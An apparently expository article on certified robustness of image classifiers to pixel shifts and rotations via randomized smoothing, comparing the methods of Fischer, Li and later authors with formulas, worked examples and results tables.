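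For cyclic shifts with s = 10 pixels, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 5 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 23 pixels. The radius limits the straight-line length of the shift, so it covers a shift of 16 pixels right and 16 down (22.6 pixels), which is the furthest a cyclic shift can move a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image.

If an attacker shifts the picture by 10 pixels to the right, the centre of the random shifts moves by 10 pixels too. The worst case is a network that fails on every shift of more than 23.3 pixels to the right and on no others. Those shifts made up 1% of the distribution before the attack. Afterwards, the failures begin only 13.3 pixels from the centre, and the winning label's share falls to 91%. It reaches 50% when the attacker shifts the picture by 23.3 pixels. No other set of failures with the same original 1% probability would reduce the share further, because moving the centre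 to the right increases the probability of the rightmost shifts by the largest factor.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the program counts votes and uses them to estimate a lower limit for pA, with a small, chosen chance of error. It usually sets pB to 1 minus this limit, the largest value possible, and abstains if the limit is not above one half. The number of votes limits the radius. If all 1,000 votes agree and the allowed chance of error is 0.1%, the lower limit is 0.993 and the radius is 2.46 times s. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is only 3.81 times s.

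This explains a result from Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*. They tried to certify ImageNet pictures against shifts of up to 100 pixels, using 100,000 votes per picture. With s = 20 they certified none, since even a unanimous vote can certify shifts of only up to 76 pixels. They certified 50.0% with s = 30 and 55.4% with s = 40. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed between 70% and 73%.

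### Two rotations are not one

The theorem requires the transformation to compose, meaning that applying T with γ and then with β must give the same image as applying it once with β + γ. Whole-pixel cyclic shifts meet this requirement, since shifting by three pixels and then by four is the same as shifting by seven, and no image information is lost.

Interpolation breaks the rule. Even a half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation is enough to show it:

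```
original                        0  0  1     0    0
moved half a pixel, twice       0  0  0.25  0.5  0.25
moved one pixel, once           0  0  0     1    0
```

The two results are 0.61 apart in L2 distance. Rotations have the same problem at nearly every pixel, so rotating a picture twice by 15° blurs it more than rotating it once by 30°. After the attacker rotates the picture, the smoothed classifier rotates it again before taking its vote, and the theorem does not cover pictures rotated twice.

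Fischer and colleagues tested the formula on rotations anyway. They computed a radius for each of 30 CIFAR-10 pictures and then tried random rotations within it. For 14 of the 30, they found a rotation that changed the label. When they replaced the double rotation with a single one in a version of this test, the violations disappeared, so interpolation had caused them.

The uncertified vote still seems to defend well against rotations chosen to fool a single network. Fischer and colleagues attacked ordinary networks with the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30°, which left 26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting on the same attacked images gave 85% and 76%. An attacker who chose rotations to fool the vote instead might do better.

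Image borders also prevent shifts from composing exactly. Moving the row 3 5 7 8 9 one pixel right and then one pixel left gives 3 5 7 8 0 with black filling and 3 5 7 8 8 with reflected filling. Li and colleagues exclude black filling for this reason but treat shifts with reflected filling as composing, which the example contradicts. The affected strip is wide for shifts of 100 pixels, so the theorem does not strictly support their shift certificates.

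### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

Fischer and colleagues handle rotations by making the network indifferent to the interpolation error. Suppose that a double rotation never differs from the matching single rotation by more than an L2 distance of E. Their method then works as follows:

1. Turn the picture by a random angle.
2. Make thousands of copies of the turned picture, add different random pixel noise to each, and take the majority label.
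3. Use the radius formula for pixel noise to check that no change of L2 length up to E could alter this majority.
4. Repeat for 50 to 200 angles and take the majority of the majorities.
5. Use the radius formula again, this time for the angle.

Step 3 makes the double and single rotations interchangeable, so the theorem applies in step 5. The program estimates E by sampling random angles and bounding the attacker's rotation with interval arithmetic. If the bound fails with a small probability ρ, the formula still holds with pA replaced by pA − ρ and pB by pB + ρ. To keep E small, Fischer and colleagues black out everything outside a circle and blur the picture slightly before classifying it.

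The nested votes take a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, using 50 angles with 15,000 noisy copies per angle requires 750,000 runs of the network. Including the estimate of E, a certificate took about 144 seconds for rotations of up to 10° and 174 seconds for up to 30°. At 99% confidence per certificate, certified accuracy was 37% for the smaller range and 22% for the larger.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 16% for rotations of up to 30°, at about 470 seconds per picture. Bounding the interpolation error E over every rotation took too long on large pictures, so Fischer and colleagues checked only ten random rotations, and the certificate formally holds only against random attacks. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed a programming error that had affected the published results.

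### Sampling the angles densely

Li and colleagues smooth over shifts directly, but for rotations their vote uses only pixel noise and never turns the picture a second time. They rotate the original to many closely spaced angles αᵢ and certify each rotated picture against pixel changes of L2 length R. If every picture in between is closer than R to one of these, the label can't change anywhere in the range. The condition is

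$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_i\ \big\|x_{\alpha}-x_{\alpha_i}\big\|_2 \;<\; R$$

where x with the index α is the picture rotated by α. For example, pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and pA = 0.99 gives R = 1.16.

To bound the left side, they place a second, finer set of angles between each neighbouring pair, measure the distances there, and add an allowance based on a Lipschitz constant, much as DeepG does for single pixels. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 angles with 200 finer steps between neighbours. The finer steps involve only the picture, so this part took less than two seconds. The network has to classify noisy copies only at the 556 main angles, with up to 10,000 copies at each. The program stops sampling at an angle once R is clearly large enough, and stops without certifying the picture if any angle fails.

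The table gives accuracy in percent. Li and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each dataset and allowed a 0.1% chance of error per certificate. The last column repeats the results of Fischer and colleagues, who allowed 1%. The attacks included random search and two stronger adaptive methods, and the table shows the lowest accuracy across the attacks.

| Pictures and range | Ordinary network, under attack | Li and colleagues, under attack | Li and colleagues, certified | Fischer and colleagues, certified |
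| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, shifts up to 20 pixels | 4.2 | 86.0 | 80.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 65.4 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 21.4 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 22 |
| ImageNet, shifts up to 100 pixels | 46.2 | 69.2 | 50.0 | – |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 37.0 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 16 (random attacks only) |

A certificate usually took less than 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. Apart from the small chance of error and the border problem with shifts, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For ImageNet rotations, these two are seven percentage points apart.

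On ImageNet, the rotation certificate added almost no practical robustness. Under attack, the smoothed classifier was 37.8% accurate and the ordinary network 37.0%, but on unaltered pictures their accuracies were 46.2% and 74.4%. The smoothed classifier is less accurate on these because it has to recognise pictures under heavy pixel noise. Halving the noise raised its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 55.6% but cut the certified share to 9.8%, and doubling the noise lowered both. Smoothing over shifts adds no pixel noise, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by only about two points.

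Exact proofs have since reached comparable results on small networks. Super-DeepG certified 65% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 10°, in under eight seconds each and with no chance of error, although on a different network.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier's vote, and the underlying network may still fail. With pA = 0.99, the network could be mislabelling one random shift in a hundred, and an attacker could use any of those shifts if the network were used without the vote. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also describes the certificate as applying to the smoothed classifier. A deployed system therefore has the guarantee only if it runs the vote on every picture.

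Most of these certificates also start from the unrotated original. They show that a test picture would keep its label if someone rotated it, and certified accuracy on a test set then predicts accuracy on new pictures. A system in use receives pictures that may already be rotated, and it has no originals to compare them with. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute a set of all the originals that could have produced the picture, and bound E over that set. On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, they certified that the label matched the original's for 81% of the digits, taking about 25 seconds for each. On ImageNet the set was far too large, giving an E of around 40, while the method works only up to about 2.

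The guarantee depends on how the image border is treated. Li and colleagues blacken everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture so that rotation adds no new black corners, which discards about a fifth of the picture's area. None of these guarantees covers crop shifts. Neither study reports a certificate for rotation and shift together, the attack that Engstrom and colleagues used, and Fischer and colleagues note that this combination doesn't compose.

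The chance of error applies to each certificate separately. Among 500 certificates, an average of at most 0.5 would be wrong if that chance is 0.1%, and at most five if it is 1%.

### Later methods

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 39% of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 10°. The method also handles all six affine parameters at once. It avoids the interpolation error by adding the attacker's angle to the random angle before transforming the picture, so the picture is rotated only once. This fits an attacker who sets the angle in a simulator, but not one who supplies an already rotated photograph. Alfarra and colleagues say their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li or Fischer and colleagues.

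*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) calculates numerically how fast the vote can change as the parameters change, so it can handle combinations of transformations that have no simple formula. For brightness changes combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, it certified 46% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 2% for the method of Li and colleagues. For contrast changes combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels, it certified only 9%, because the winning label often got less than half of the votes. The method took about three seconds per picture with 1,000 votes. It can't handle rotation.

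For shifts alone, Korzh and colleagues report 49%, compared with 45% for *GSmooth* (2022), which targets transformations that don't compose, and 28% for Li and colleagues. The last comparison is doubtful, because Li and colleagues reported 50% for shifts of up to 100 pixels in length, and a shift of 56 pixels in both directions has a length of 79. With normally distributed shifts, the new method's radius formula reduces to theirs, so the difference probably comes from the networks, the noise or the number of votes.

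*COMMIT* (2024) applies dense sampling to vehicle detectors that combine a camera with lidar, a laser distance sensor. It certifies that a detector still finds a vehicle, and places the bounding box around it accurately enough, while the vehicle turns about its vertical axis or moves along the road.

Other recent work improves certificates for pixel noise, which matters for rotations too because Fischer and colleagues name resistance to pixel noise as the main limit on their method. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gets tighter bounds on the vote shares from the same number of runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It uses a linear approximation of the network around each picture, so its certificates are presumably only as reliable as that approximation.

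*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, November 2026) drops the fixed list of transformations. For each picture, the method finds the 500 most similar ones in the training data and adds noise mainly in the directions in which those differ. On a test of whether a face is smiling, it certified 92% of pictures at a noise level where ordinary pixel noise certified 45%, although the two certified regions differ in shape and size. The new method's region is an ellipsoid around the picture, with no stated range in degrees or pixels, so the certificate doesn't show whether a 5° rotation is safe.
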